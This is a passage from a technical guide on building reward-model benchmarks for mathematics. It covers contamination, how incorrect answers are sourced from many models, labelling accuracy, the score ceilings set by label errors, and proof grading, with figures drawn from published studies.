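| Question | Reward for "about 2.3 hours" | Reward for "they never meet" | Result |
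|---|---|---|---|
| The cars drive toward each other | 2.2 | 0.4 | Win |
| The cars drive in opposite directions | 1.9 | 0.6 | Loss |

A reward model that ignored the question would give each answer the same reward in both rows, so it would always get one comparison right and the other wrong. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%. If an item counts only when both comparisons are right, this model would score 0%, and a model that assigned rewards at random would average 25%.

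Models trained on pairs give rewards that are comparable only within one question, so a benchmark can't reliably use the simpler test of scoring one answer under two questions and checking that the reward falls. The two questions should also contain the same numbers where possible. Otherwise, a reward model can score the correct answer higher just by matching its numbers to those in the question.

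An even easier check is to rerun the whole benchmark with the questions removed. Items that a reward model still gets right may be fair tests of arithmetic or logic, but they are weak tests of whether it understood the problem. If accuracy barely falls, the benchmark needs more items that depend on the question.

### Contamination and unseen questions

Many reward-model benchmarks reuse questions from public test sets. RM-Bench draws on the same pool as RewardBench, and the correctness part of PPE uses five well-known evaluations, including MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Reusing questions saves work because the answers are known, but it causes two problems.

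Reusing existing questions causes two problems. First, a reward model, or the language model it was built from, may have seen the questions and their solutions in training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Second, if the benchmark shares questions with the test of the final policy, a reward model that has memorized them will look good on both, and the correlation used to check whether the benchmark predicts policy performance will be too high. Malik and colleagues give this second problem as their main reason for collecting new questions.

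The check can also fail if the policy was trained on the test questions. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which training with random rewards or incorrect labels still produced large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but smaller ones for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They attribute the difference to test questions in Qwen's training data. When a policy improves even with random rewards, its results can't show which reward model is better.

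About 70% of the questions in RewardBench 2 come from unpublished conversations between real users and chatbots.

| Domain | Questions | Source | What the reward model has to recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | False statements and other basic errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users | Whether an answer obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Users | Correct solutions, from school geometry to college calculus |
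| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an earlier dataset | When to comply and when to refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Users | Answers that address the question asked |
| Ties | 102 | Malik and colleagues | That several answers can be equally correct |

Malik and colleagues filtered the questions in four steps:

1. They started from unreleased user questions in WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent.
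2. They rated the questions for quality with a tool called QuRater, sorted them by topic with a classifier, and inspected them by hand.
3. They compared them with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped.
4. They cut a first set of about 3,000 questions to 1,865 through further manual checks.

Some domains needed more work. For precise instruction following, they added a rule to each user's question and removed combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names in a question unrelated to code. They also dropped rules so strict that obeying them ruined the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. For safety, they left out four categories on which developers disagree, including subjective matters and questions too vague to answer.

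The third step protects against overlap with the tests used on policies, but not with the data used to train reward models. The Safety questions come from an existing dataset, so a reward model could have been trained on them. The user questions were unseen only until the benchmark became public.

Pan and colleagues list several ways to slow the leak of benchmark questions into training data, such as hiding the answers, encrypting the files, or adding a marker string that lets developers filter the benchmark out. All of these depend on other people's cooperation or become less effective over time. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark for models that write code, keeps collecting new problems from programming-contest sites and records when each one appeared, so that a tester can use only problems newer than the model. A reward-model benchmark could do the same with contest mathematics, but its developers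 would have to collect and label new answers for every batch.

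## Collecting incorrect answers from many models

After choosing the questions, a designer needs incorrect answers to compare with the correct ones. Early benchmarks often used one incorrect answer per question, which can mislead in two ways. If one author wrote the correct answers and another wrote the incorrect ones, a reward model can score well by recognizing the author, without following the mathematics. And as with the treasure problem, a reward model that catches one error may still miss others.

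An invented example shows how large the second problem can be. Suppose a reward model ranks every solution correctly except that it overrates one kind of error, which appears in 10% of a policy's wrong answers. With one random wrong answer per question, the reward model fails 10% of questions and scores 90%. With nine independent wrong answers, it fails 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). A best-of-N set with 25 wrong answers would contain the error 93% of the time, so the reward model that scored 90% on the benchmark would nearly always select a wrong answer.

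### RewardMATH

RewardBench's mathematics items had both problems. Kim and colleagues give an example that asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution reaches the correct answer, 900, in two lines. The incorrect solution comes from a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on human feedback. It has eight steps, opens in a chatty first person, and gets 225 because it miscounts the factors of 2 in 240. On average, the human solutions are 218.9 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the machine-written ones 407.1, partly because people do some steps in their heads.

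RewardMATH uses problems from the same set, MATH500, but changes both the correct and incorrect solutions. GPT-4 rewrote each human solution step by step, so that the correct solutions also read like machine-written ones. The nine incorrect solutions come from a pool of 14 open and closed models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. Kim and colleagues describe the design as a guard against hasty generalization, or drawing a conclusion from too few cases.

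*AceMath* reports that some reward models with about 95% or more on RewardBench's mathematics items scored 20% to 37% on RewardMATH. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, for example, fell from 98.7% to 20.5%. Two larger reward models specialized in mathematics fell less: Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B went from 96.0% to 68.5%, and AceMath-72B-RM from 97.1% to 68.9%. These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's reward models, but they show how much the choice of answers can affect results.

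Part of the fall comes from the harder format, since random scores would win 50% of the time against one incorrect answer and 10% against nine. An intermediate test in a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, largely the same team, makes it possible to separate the effect of the format from that of the choice of answers. This test compares the rewritten solution with one incorrect answer from a randomly chosen model. The last column gives accuracy on MATH500 when each reward model selects among 64 answers from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

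| Reward model | Human solution, one GPT-4 error | Rewritten solution, one error from a random model | Rewritten solution, nine errors | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 67.5 | 20.5 | 37.8 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 75.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 50.6 | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 79.9 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 52.8 |
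| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8 | 60.9 | 20.3 | 37.0 |

ArmoRM's score fell 31 points when the answers changed but each comparison still had one correct and one incorrect answer. It fell another 47 points when each comparison included eight more incorrect answers. Oasst fell to chance in the intermediate test, so its 95.1% on the original pairs reflected almost no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

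The last three models in the table, all process reward models, moved the other way. ReasonEval failed to prefer the correct human solution in 85% of the original pairs, far worse than random scoring, yet it was about as good as ArmoRM at selecting answers. *AceMath* suggests that the missing steps in human solutions may explain the Skywork model's low score on those pairs, and this explanation would also fit ReasonEval. A benchmark can therefore underrate a reward model, as well as overrate it, because of who wrote the answers.

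Apart from the GPT-4 family, most language models used as judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH, because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same mark and a tie counts as a loss. This is partly because their marks are coarse, so a low score doesn't prove that a judge would fail at comparing two solutions directly.

### Sixteen ways to choose the answers

Kim and colleagues built 16 versions of a benchmark from MATH500 problems and ran 14 reward models on each. They measured how well the scores tracked γ, the degree of overoptimization, using correctness as the true reward. The table shows ten of the designs, all of which require every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one.

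| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | r² with γ, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r² with γ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One from GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | One from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from Gemma-2-27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
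| GPT-4o rewrite | Three restyled copies of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Three from different models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from different models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from different models | Three from different models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

(The paper puts the pool of models at 13, but its table of their shares lists 11.)

Replacing only the human solution raised r² from 0.03 to 0.18, replacing only the GPT-4 errors raised it to 0.25, and replacing both raised it to 0.82. After either change alone, one side of every pair still had a single, recognizable author. GRM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model, preferred the GPT-4o rewrite to the GPT-4 error in 98.4% of pairs, but in only 42.8% when the errors came from random models. It was also among the worst at selecting answers. Oasst's score fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions,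 even though the problems and errors stayed the same.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five recent reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They found that the models still favor or penalize answers according to how closely the writing resembles that of particular language models. A simple correction to the reward models' internal representations reduced some other biases but did not fix this one. A benchmark designer who wants to remove authorship as a clue therefore has to do it when choosing the answers.

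When all the errors come from one model, the result also depends on which model is used. With the GPT-4o rewrite as the correct answer, r² was 0.50 for errors from Gemma-2-27B, 0.68 for Qwen1.5-7B, 0.70 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.75 for Mixtral-8x7B. A designer can't know in advance which model will work best. Errors from random models gave a higher r² than any of these, and a second random draw changed it by only 0.001.

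More answers don't help much if they repeat the same mistake. For the perfect-cube problem, Kim and colleagues print three restyled copies of a GPT-4o answer and three answers from different models:

| Source | Answer (900 is correct) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, concise | 450 | Adds one factor of 2 where two are missing |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 450 | The same |
| GPT-4o, detailed with formatting | 450 | The same |
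| GPT-3.5 | 120 | Divides instead of supplying the missing factors |
| Gemma-2-27B | 225 | Supplies the missing 3s and 5s but no 2s |
| WizardMath-7B | 3 | Gets the rule for the exponents wrong |

If three incorrect answers omit the same factor of 2, a reward model that doesn't detect the error could score all three above the correct answer, but these failures would reveal only one weakness.

Kim and colleagues measured variety by turning each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the embeddings of answers to the same problem:

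$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1 - \text{cosine similarity}_i\right)$$

Here K is the number of problems, and the cosine similarity is 1 when embeddings point in the same direction. Incorrect answers from different models had a diversity of 0.0265, compared with 0.0056 for restyled copies. The gap was smaller for correct answers, at 0.0151 compared with 0.0107. All four numbers are close to zero because the answers are about the same problem. Two different explanations of the same mistake can count as more diverse than two similar solutions with different mistakes, because the measure doesn't identify errors.

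The comparison between copies and different models is also flawed because the errors differ in source and kind as well as in variety. The copies all come from GPT-4o, which also wrote the correct answer, and Kim and colleagues describe their errors as artificial. The other errors arose naturally when models tried to solve the problem. No design used a single GPT-4o error to separate these effects. Differences in length are a less likely explanation, because r² fell from 0.41 to 0.34 when Kim and colleagues compared only answers in the same style, in a related design with three correct and three incorrect versions.

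With only 14 reward models, small differences between designs are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.94 for an r² of 0.82, and roughly 0 to 0.42 for an r² of 0.03. The advantage of the rewritten solution with a random error over the original pairs is therefore probably not due to chance, but the gain from three errors to nine could be.

The type of reward model also matters. For the nine outcome reward models alone, the published scores give an r² of about 0.34 when human solutions are paired with GPT-4 errors, and 0.87 when rewritten solutions are paired with random errors. The original pairs were therefore a poor but not useless guide to outcome models. Much of the near-zero result for those pairs comes from including process reward models, which did badly on terse human solutions.

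### The rank of an answer and the model that wrote it

Wen and colleagues seem to contradict these results, concluding that an answer's rank affects the benchmark's predictions more than which model wrote it. In one experiment, they drew both the chosen and rejected answers from a single model, and repeated this for four models. They then correlated accuracy on each set with the normalised drop ratio, their measure of how much of the available gain a reward model delivers.

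| Source of the answers | Spearman correlation, best-of-N | Spearman correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Llama-3-8B, also the policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| RewardBench's original answers, from several sources | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Answers from the policy itself gave the highest correlation under PPO but the lowest under best-of-N. Most of the differences are small relative to the variation between random draws in the single-model results, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05. A designer can therefore build a useful benchmark without sampling every answer from the policy that will use the reward model. This helps with public benchmarks, which have to serve many policies.

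In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues collected many answers to each question, ranked them by true reward, and took chosen and rejected answers from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the chosen answers came from the middle ranks and the rejected answers from lower ones. It best predicted PPO results when the chosen answers came from the higher ranks and the rejected answers from the middle. Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so the policy ends up producing high-ranking answers, and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from slightly worse ones. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which normally limits how far the policy moves, and this probably increased the difference between PPO and best-of-N.

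Applying that result to mathematics takes some care, because grading solutions only by correctness gives just two ranks. A designer could grade incorrect solutions more finely, for example by the number of correct steps before the first error. A benchmark for PPO would then include more near misses, and one for best-of-N would include more ordinary mistakes. This extrapolates from an experiment that used mixed questions and treated another reward model's score as the true reward.

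The two studies' findings conflict less than they first appear to. In Wen and colleagues' single-model sets, the same model wrote the chosen and rejected answers, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart by source. In Kim and colleagues' one-against-one designs, the correct and incorrect answers almost always came from different sources. The source of an answer may therefore matter much more when it reveals which answer is correct.

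The two experiments also used different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues used ten that differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. These models probably shared most of their stylistic preferences, and a preference shared by all ten has little effect on their ranking. Kim and colleagues used 14 public models with different training data and designs, so their preferences could vary widely. This makes their experiment closer to the choice a developer faces and better suited to detecting authorship effects.

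Researchers may still disagree about why the source matters. Kim and colleagues didn't control for rank, and a weak model's errors may be easier to spot than a strong model's, so some of the differences they found between sources could reflect the quality of the wrong answers. Settling this would require varying source and rank separately and testing a diverse group of reward models.

### More answers or more questions

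Each extra answer costs money to produce, label and score, so a designer with a fixed budget must choose between more answers per question and more questions. Wen and colleagues first compared two answers per question with five, keeping the questions the same. With five answers, the Spearman correlation for pairwise accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.656 under best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. The results also became more stable, with the standard deviation between random draws under best-of-N falling from 0.039 to 0.015.

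That comparison gives five answers per question an advantage because they provide more data. Wen and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of answers and varied the number per question. For both best-of-N and PPO, adding answers per question generally improved the correlation more than adding questions, but the advantage shrank as the benchmark grew. More answers per question also helped when Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct replaced Llama as the policy.

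The result was weaker when they fixed the amount of labelling, measured by the number of times an annotator compares two answers. To simulate annotators who sometimes make mistakes, they used the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards divided by 0.5. An annotator then picks the better of two answers 73% of the time if their true rewards differ by 0.5, and 88% if they differ by 1.

Sorting five answers can take seven comparisons even with the most efficient method. A budget of 700 comparisons therefore covers 700 questions with two answers each, or about 100 questions with five. More answers per question still helped under best-of-N, though with a small budget the benefit soon faded as the number of answers grew. They gave no significant advantage under PPO.

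The test with a fixed number of answers is more relevant for mathematics and code, because a checker can label each solution separately. Labelling ten solutions therefore takes about ten times as much work as labelling one, and nobody has to sort them. For essays or advice, where people compare answers, the test with a fixed labelling budget is more useful.

Adding incorrect answers to each question can't fully replace adding questions, because one-to-many accuracy scores each question as a single win or loss. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, whether each question has three incorrect answers or nine.

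### A procedure for building the answer sets

Newer benchmarks also use answers from many models, though the number of models varies. Three examples from 2026 are *Long-form RewardBench*, for long answers; *LegalRewardBench*, for legal tasks; and *RMGAP*, which tests whether reward models adapt to different preferences.

| Benchmark | Models that supply answers | Answers compared per question |
|---|---|---|
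| RewardMATH | 14 | 1 correct, 9 incorrect |
| AceMath-RewardBench | 8 | 8, drawn from a pool of 64 |
| RewardBench 2 | 20, plus some human answers | 1 correct, 3 incorrect in most domains |
| *Long-form RewardBench* | More than 15 | 1 chosen, 3 rejected |
| *LegalRewardBench* | About 30 | 1 chosen, 1 rejected |
| *RMGAP* | 7 | 4 |

None of these benchmarks shows how many models are enough. Kim and colleagues compared single models with a pool of about a dozen, but didn't test any sizes in between. Eight to fourteen models is therefore a reasonable starting point based on practice rather than a measured optimum.

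Even in a large pool of models, authorship remains a clue to which answers are correct if strong models write most of the correct answers and weak models write most of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues also built a safety test with answers from nine models. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Dolphin, wrote 47% of the rejected answers but only 25% of the chosen ones, while Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 11.6% of the chosen answers and 1.3% of the rejected ones.

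Using a large pool of models also doesn't make chosen and rejected answers equally long. In *LegalRewardBench*, chosen answers are on average 3% longer than rejected ones for knowledge questions, but 48% longer for analysis questions. Having a model rewrite the correct solutions may not fix this either. GPT-4o's rewrite of the human solution to the perfect-cube problem still has only two steps and is almost identical to the original.

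The following procedure is for a mathematics benchmark. The numerical limits are starting points that a designer should adjust after a trial run.

1. Choose eight to fourteen models from several families, with some weaker and some stronger than the intended policy. Include the policy itself if the benchmark serves only one.
2. Sample about eight solutions per problem from each model, with the same instructions for all. Ask for numbered steps and a final answer, but don't ask for deliberate mistakes, because artificial errors may differ from natural ones in ways that a reward model can detect.
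3. Label the solutions and draw the correct and incorrect ones from the same pool. Where possible, take a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem from the same model. Then count how often each model appears on each side, and redraw if any model appears mostly on one.
4. Use at least three incorrect solutions per problem, each from a different model. Use nine if the reward model will select from large sets of answers and the budget allows it. Add two or three correct solutions from different models, so that the result doesn't depend on one author's style.
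5. Match length and number of steps within each problem. For example, keep incorrect solutions within 25% of the correct solution's length and within two steps of it. Replace solutions that don't fit instead of padding or cutting them, since edits can introduce new clues.
6. Test the match with a scorer that always prefers the longest solution, and then with one that always prefers the shortest. With one correct and nine incorrect solutions, each should be right about 10% of the time. Repeat the test with the number of steps, and check each level of difficulty separately, because an overall average can hide the kind of gap found in *LegalRewardBench*.
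7. Limit each problem to one or two incorrect solutions with the same final answer, and read a sample to see whether the errors really differ. Final answers are only a rough guide. GPT-4 and Gemma-2-27B both answered 225 to the perfect-cube problem, but GPT-4 miscounted the factors of 240 and Gemma left out the missing 2s.
8. Keep the unused solutions and draw the answer sets again with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a random draw. *AceMath* averages its benchmark scores over 100 such draws. *RMGAP* computes its choice of model from a seed and each record's ID, so anyone can reproduce the assignment. If the order of the leading reward models changes from draw to draw, the benchmark needs more problems or more answers before it can rank them.

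## Labelling answers for correctness and quality at scale

How an answer should be labelled depends on how the benchmark's designer defines "better". For example, two solutions might both correctly conclude that a pentagon has five diagonals. The first counts two diagonals at each of the five corners and halves the total because every diagonal has two ends. The second states that a polygon has as many diagonals as sides, which is true of a pentagon but false in general (a hexagon has nine diagonals). A designer who labels by final answer would mark both solutions correct, while one who labels by reasoning would reject the second.

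An answer key is enough to label final answers, but labelling the reasoning requires a person or model that can follow every step. When two solutions are sound but one is clearer, the label has to come from people's preferences or a marking scheme, and it should allow ties.

### Labelling methods and their usual errors

| Method | Bad answers it tends to pass | Good answers it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
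| Answer matching | Right result, faulty reasoning | Right result in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Code that breaks only on untested inputs | Working code that the test program can't run |
| Human checking | Solutions with an error the checker overlooks | Valid methods the checker doesn't recognize |
| Language-model judge | Convincing solutions to problems the judge can't solve | Solutions that differ from the reference |
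| Deliberately flawed answers | None, if the chosen answers are sound | Answers in which the intended flaw did no harm |

Answer matching errs mostly by failing correct answers, as the rule-based checker did with 0.028672 in the treasure problem. Such mistakes end up among the rejected answers, especially those from strong models. If a model solves a share $a$ of the problems and the checker fails a share $m$ of its correct answers, the share of its "incorrect" answers that are really correct is

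$$\frac{am}{am + (1-a)}$$

Suppose an automatic checker rejects every wrong answer but also 10% of correct ones. For a model that solves 30% of the problems, about 4% of the rejected answers are actually correct. For a model that solves 80%, the share is about 29%. A benchmark designer with little time for manual checks should therefore spend it on the strongest models' rejected answers.

User questions come without an answer key. For the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues provisionally treated the models' most common answer as correct. They then checked every item by hand, because programs often misidentify the final answer in a solution.

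For code, Kim and colleagues sorted answers with the tests from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming problems, but tests catch only the faults they cover. Suppose a function looks for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing it whenever it finds a larger number. It passes any test whose list contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for the list −3, −1, −2.

Designers sometimes label an answer according to how they produced it. Malik and colleagues made the rejected answers in their Focus domain by slightly altering the user's question and having a model answer the altered version. They checked this method but not every item, so a rejected answer that also suits the original question could be mislabelled.

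Language-model judges can label almost anything, but their accuracy depends on whether they could solve the problem themselves. Across eight open models, *Confidence as a Reward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's score on mathematics problems and its accuracy as a judge on RewardMATH. Judges' errors are therefore likely to cluster in the hardest questions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges with external checking tools did better than ordinary judges on pairs from RewardMATH's 483 problems, though it ran the tool-using judges only once.

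### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain a faulty step. Mathematicians read solutions from twelve open models and marked the first error, if any. The table covers only solutions with correct final answers.

| Problems | Solutions | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
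| MATH, high-school competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Answer matching would have labelled all 1,700 solutions correct, including those with faulty steps. On the hardest problems, a reward model would often lose points for detecting those steps. The solutions came from 2024 models, and stronger policies may reason more soundly, but faulty steps became more common as difficulty increased for every model in the study.

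A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Whether labelling it correct is an error depends on what the benchmark is meant to predict. If a developer will judge the policy only by its final answers, final-answer labels match that goal, even when they mark a lucky guess as correct. If people will read the solutions or learn from them, the labels have to cover the steps. Pan and colleagues describe a stricter test for policies, CoT-Pass@K, that gives credit only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

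### Step-level labels

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, each with a label for its first faulty step. One item asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. The label marks the step that uses the false rule. Zheng and colleagues left later steps unlabelled because people disagree about whether a step is right when it follows correctly from a wrong number.

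Zheng and colleagues used annotators who all had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an exam. The annotators also saw a reference solution, because without one they hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, one or two more were added to try to get three matching labels. Roughly 30% of solutions never got three matching labels and were discarded. Based on the published agreement rates, the total was roughly 19,000 expert judgements, or between five and six for each label kept.

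Discarding disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the benchmark easier. Even among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions.

A process reward model takes the test by scoring each step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still used ProcessBench in September 2026, the first step with a score below 0.5 counts as the predicted error. The benchmark score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones:

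$$F1 = \frac{2 \times A_{faulty} \times A_{sound}}{A_{faulty} + A_{sound}}$$

A model that never reports an error gets 100% on sound solutions and 0% on faulty ones, so its F1 is 0. The two accuracies are worth reporting as well, because reward models err in opposite directions. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tended to accept incorrect steps, while Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model tended to reject correct ones. The paper also covers solutions in which the policy rechecks its own work. A first-error label treats such a solution as faulty even if the policy later fixes the mistake.

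PRMBench (2025) labels every step of its 6,216 solutions, giving 83,456 labels in total. It used a language model to insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. Its nine test categories cover weaknesses such as overlooking a redundant step. The score averages F1 for correct steps and F1 for faulty ones. At its release, the best model scored 68.8 and people scored 83.8, so debatable labels may explain some of the gap between a model's score and 100.

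Many developers estimate step labels automatically by Monte Carlo sampling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one does, while *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) requires half to succeed for a solution's first step. A first step with one success in eight would therefore be labelled correct under SCAN's rule and incorrect under the other. These labels can be wrong, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail from a sound step.

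The method also uses a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), checking 3,144 steps with an efficient search took about 105,000 sampled completions and 36.4 million tokens, or more than 11,000 tokens per step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared human and Monte Carlo labels by training a reward model on each and testing both models on ProcessBench.

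| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 77.0 | 45.8 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 40.2 |

The model trained on the Monte Carlo set, which was larger, did better on grade-school problems, but its F1 on OlympiadBench was about a third of the other model's. This is indirect evidence about the labels, since the two training sets also contained different solutions, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on Monte Carlo labels for hard problems without a human check.

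### How often labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues state on the RewardMATH project page that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect. They credit "recent findings" but name no study, so readers can't tell who rechecked the labels, how many they checked or what they counted as an error.

In the original PRM800K paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), every labeller answered 30 control questions before the main phase, and researchers mixed more control problems into the later work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which used a different dataset, reports dropping about 20% of its data in cleaning. This removed ambiguous problems and all the work of annotators who often disagreed with others.

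Even if the 20% figure is right, it doesn't mean that a fifth of RewardBench's mathematics pairs are wrong. Each pair compares a human reference solution with a model's solution, and an error in one step label doesn't necessarily change which of the two is correct. The figure is best treated as an unsourced warning and left out of calculations.

Recent audits of automatic labels describe their methods more clearly. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation*, researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%). They were correcting existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, so they may have missed some errors. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared human labels with those of a language-model judge on 50 solutions to questions that require searching for information. Agreement was 84% overall, but that average hides large differences between types of step. Cohen's κ, which measures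 agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for the reasoning in between.

### The highest score a perfect reward model can get

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect reward model. Let $p$ be the share of chosen answers that are really incorrect, and $q$ the share of rejected answers that are really correct. Suppose a perfect reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and orders equally correct answers at random. If label errors are independent, its expected accuracy with $k$ rejected answers per question is

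$$C_k = (1-p)\,\frac{1-(1-q)^{k+1}}{(k+1)\,q} + p\,\frac{(1-q)^k}{k+1}$$

The first term covers the case where the chosen answer is correct and is as likely to score highest as any correct answer mislabelled as incorrect. The second covers the case where the chosen answer is wrong and can score highest only by chance. For pairs, the formula reduces to $1 - (p+q)/2$. The table assumes that $p$ and $q$ are equal.

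| Label error | One rejected answer | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| 2% | 98.0 | 95.6 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 95.0 | 89.2 | 76.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 79.2 | 59.0 |

The one-to-nine format, which tracked γ so well, therefore needs much cleaner labels than the pairwise format. Label errors also shrink the measured gaps between reward models. In the pairwise format, a true gap of $g$ points is measured as $(1-p-q)\,g$, so with 10% errors on each side ($p = q = 0.1$), a 10-point gap is measured as 8 points.

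A designer can estimate the ceiling from a sample. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, shows how. Its developers split the test clips by whether two sources of labels agreed, then had a person check some from each group. Labels were right for 99.3% of the agreed clips and 93.5% of the disputed ones. Weighted by the size of the groups, that gives

$$0.623 \times 99.3\% + 0.377 \times 93.5\% = 97.1\%$$

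A score well above such a ceiling means a model is reproducing the labellers' errors, perhaps by picking up the same stylistic clues. The estimate is rough because it rests on one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong.

### Grading full proofs

Problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to match, so the benchmarks for them depend on expert grades. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofBench, which has 145 problems from six competitions, with proofs by three reasoning models. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, as competition judges do, because a verdict of correct or incorrect would not distinguish a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one.

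*QEDBENCH* (2026) covers university mathematics. Its 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs in their own fields. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The scale has six levels, including 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a flaw in the exposition, so it records both correctness and quality. Graders gave full credit for valid proofs that took a different route from the reference solution. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly instructs language-model judges to use the marking scheme only as guidance.

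A designer can use such grades in a reward-model benchmark by treating proofs with 6 or 7 points as chosen answers and those with 0 or 1 as rejected answers. Proofs in between can serve as a harder test.

Automatic grades come close to expert grades on average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its automatic grader's and human experts' average grades for 170 models. Errors on single proofs can cancel out in these averages, but a reward-model benchmark needs the right label on each proof. The paper recommends keeping human checks for individual grades.

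In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested judges proof by proof on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded proofs. Each judge saw a reference solution, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 points. The table shows results on a sample of 200 proofs, with prices from May 2026.

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cost per proof |
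|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

The sample is too small to rank the four judges, but the cheapest did no worse than one that cost 100 times as much. All four were given a reference solution, so these results may not hold for proofs without one.

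### What automatic labels cost in accuracy

Pan and colleagues' scalability criterion calls for automated labelling or scoring. The proof judges easily meet it, since labelling 10,000 proofs with the cheapest judge would cost $16. The effect of their errors on the benchmark is harder to assess.

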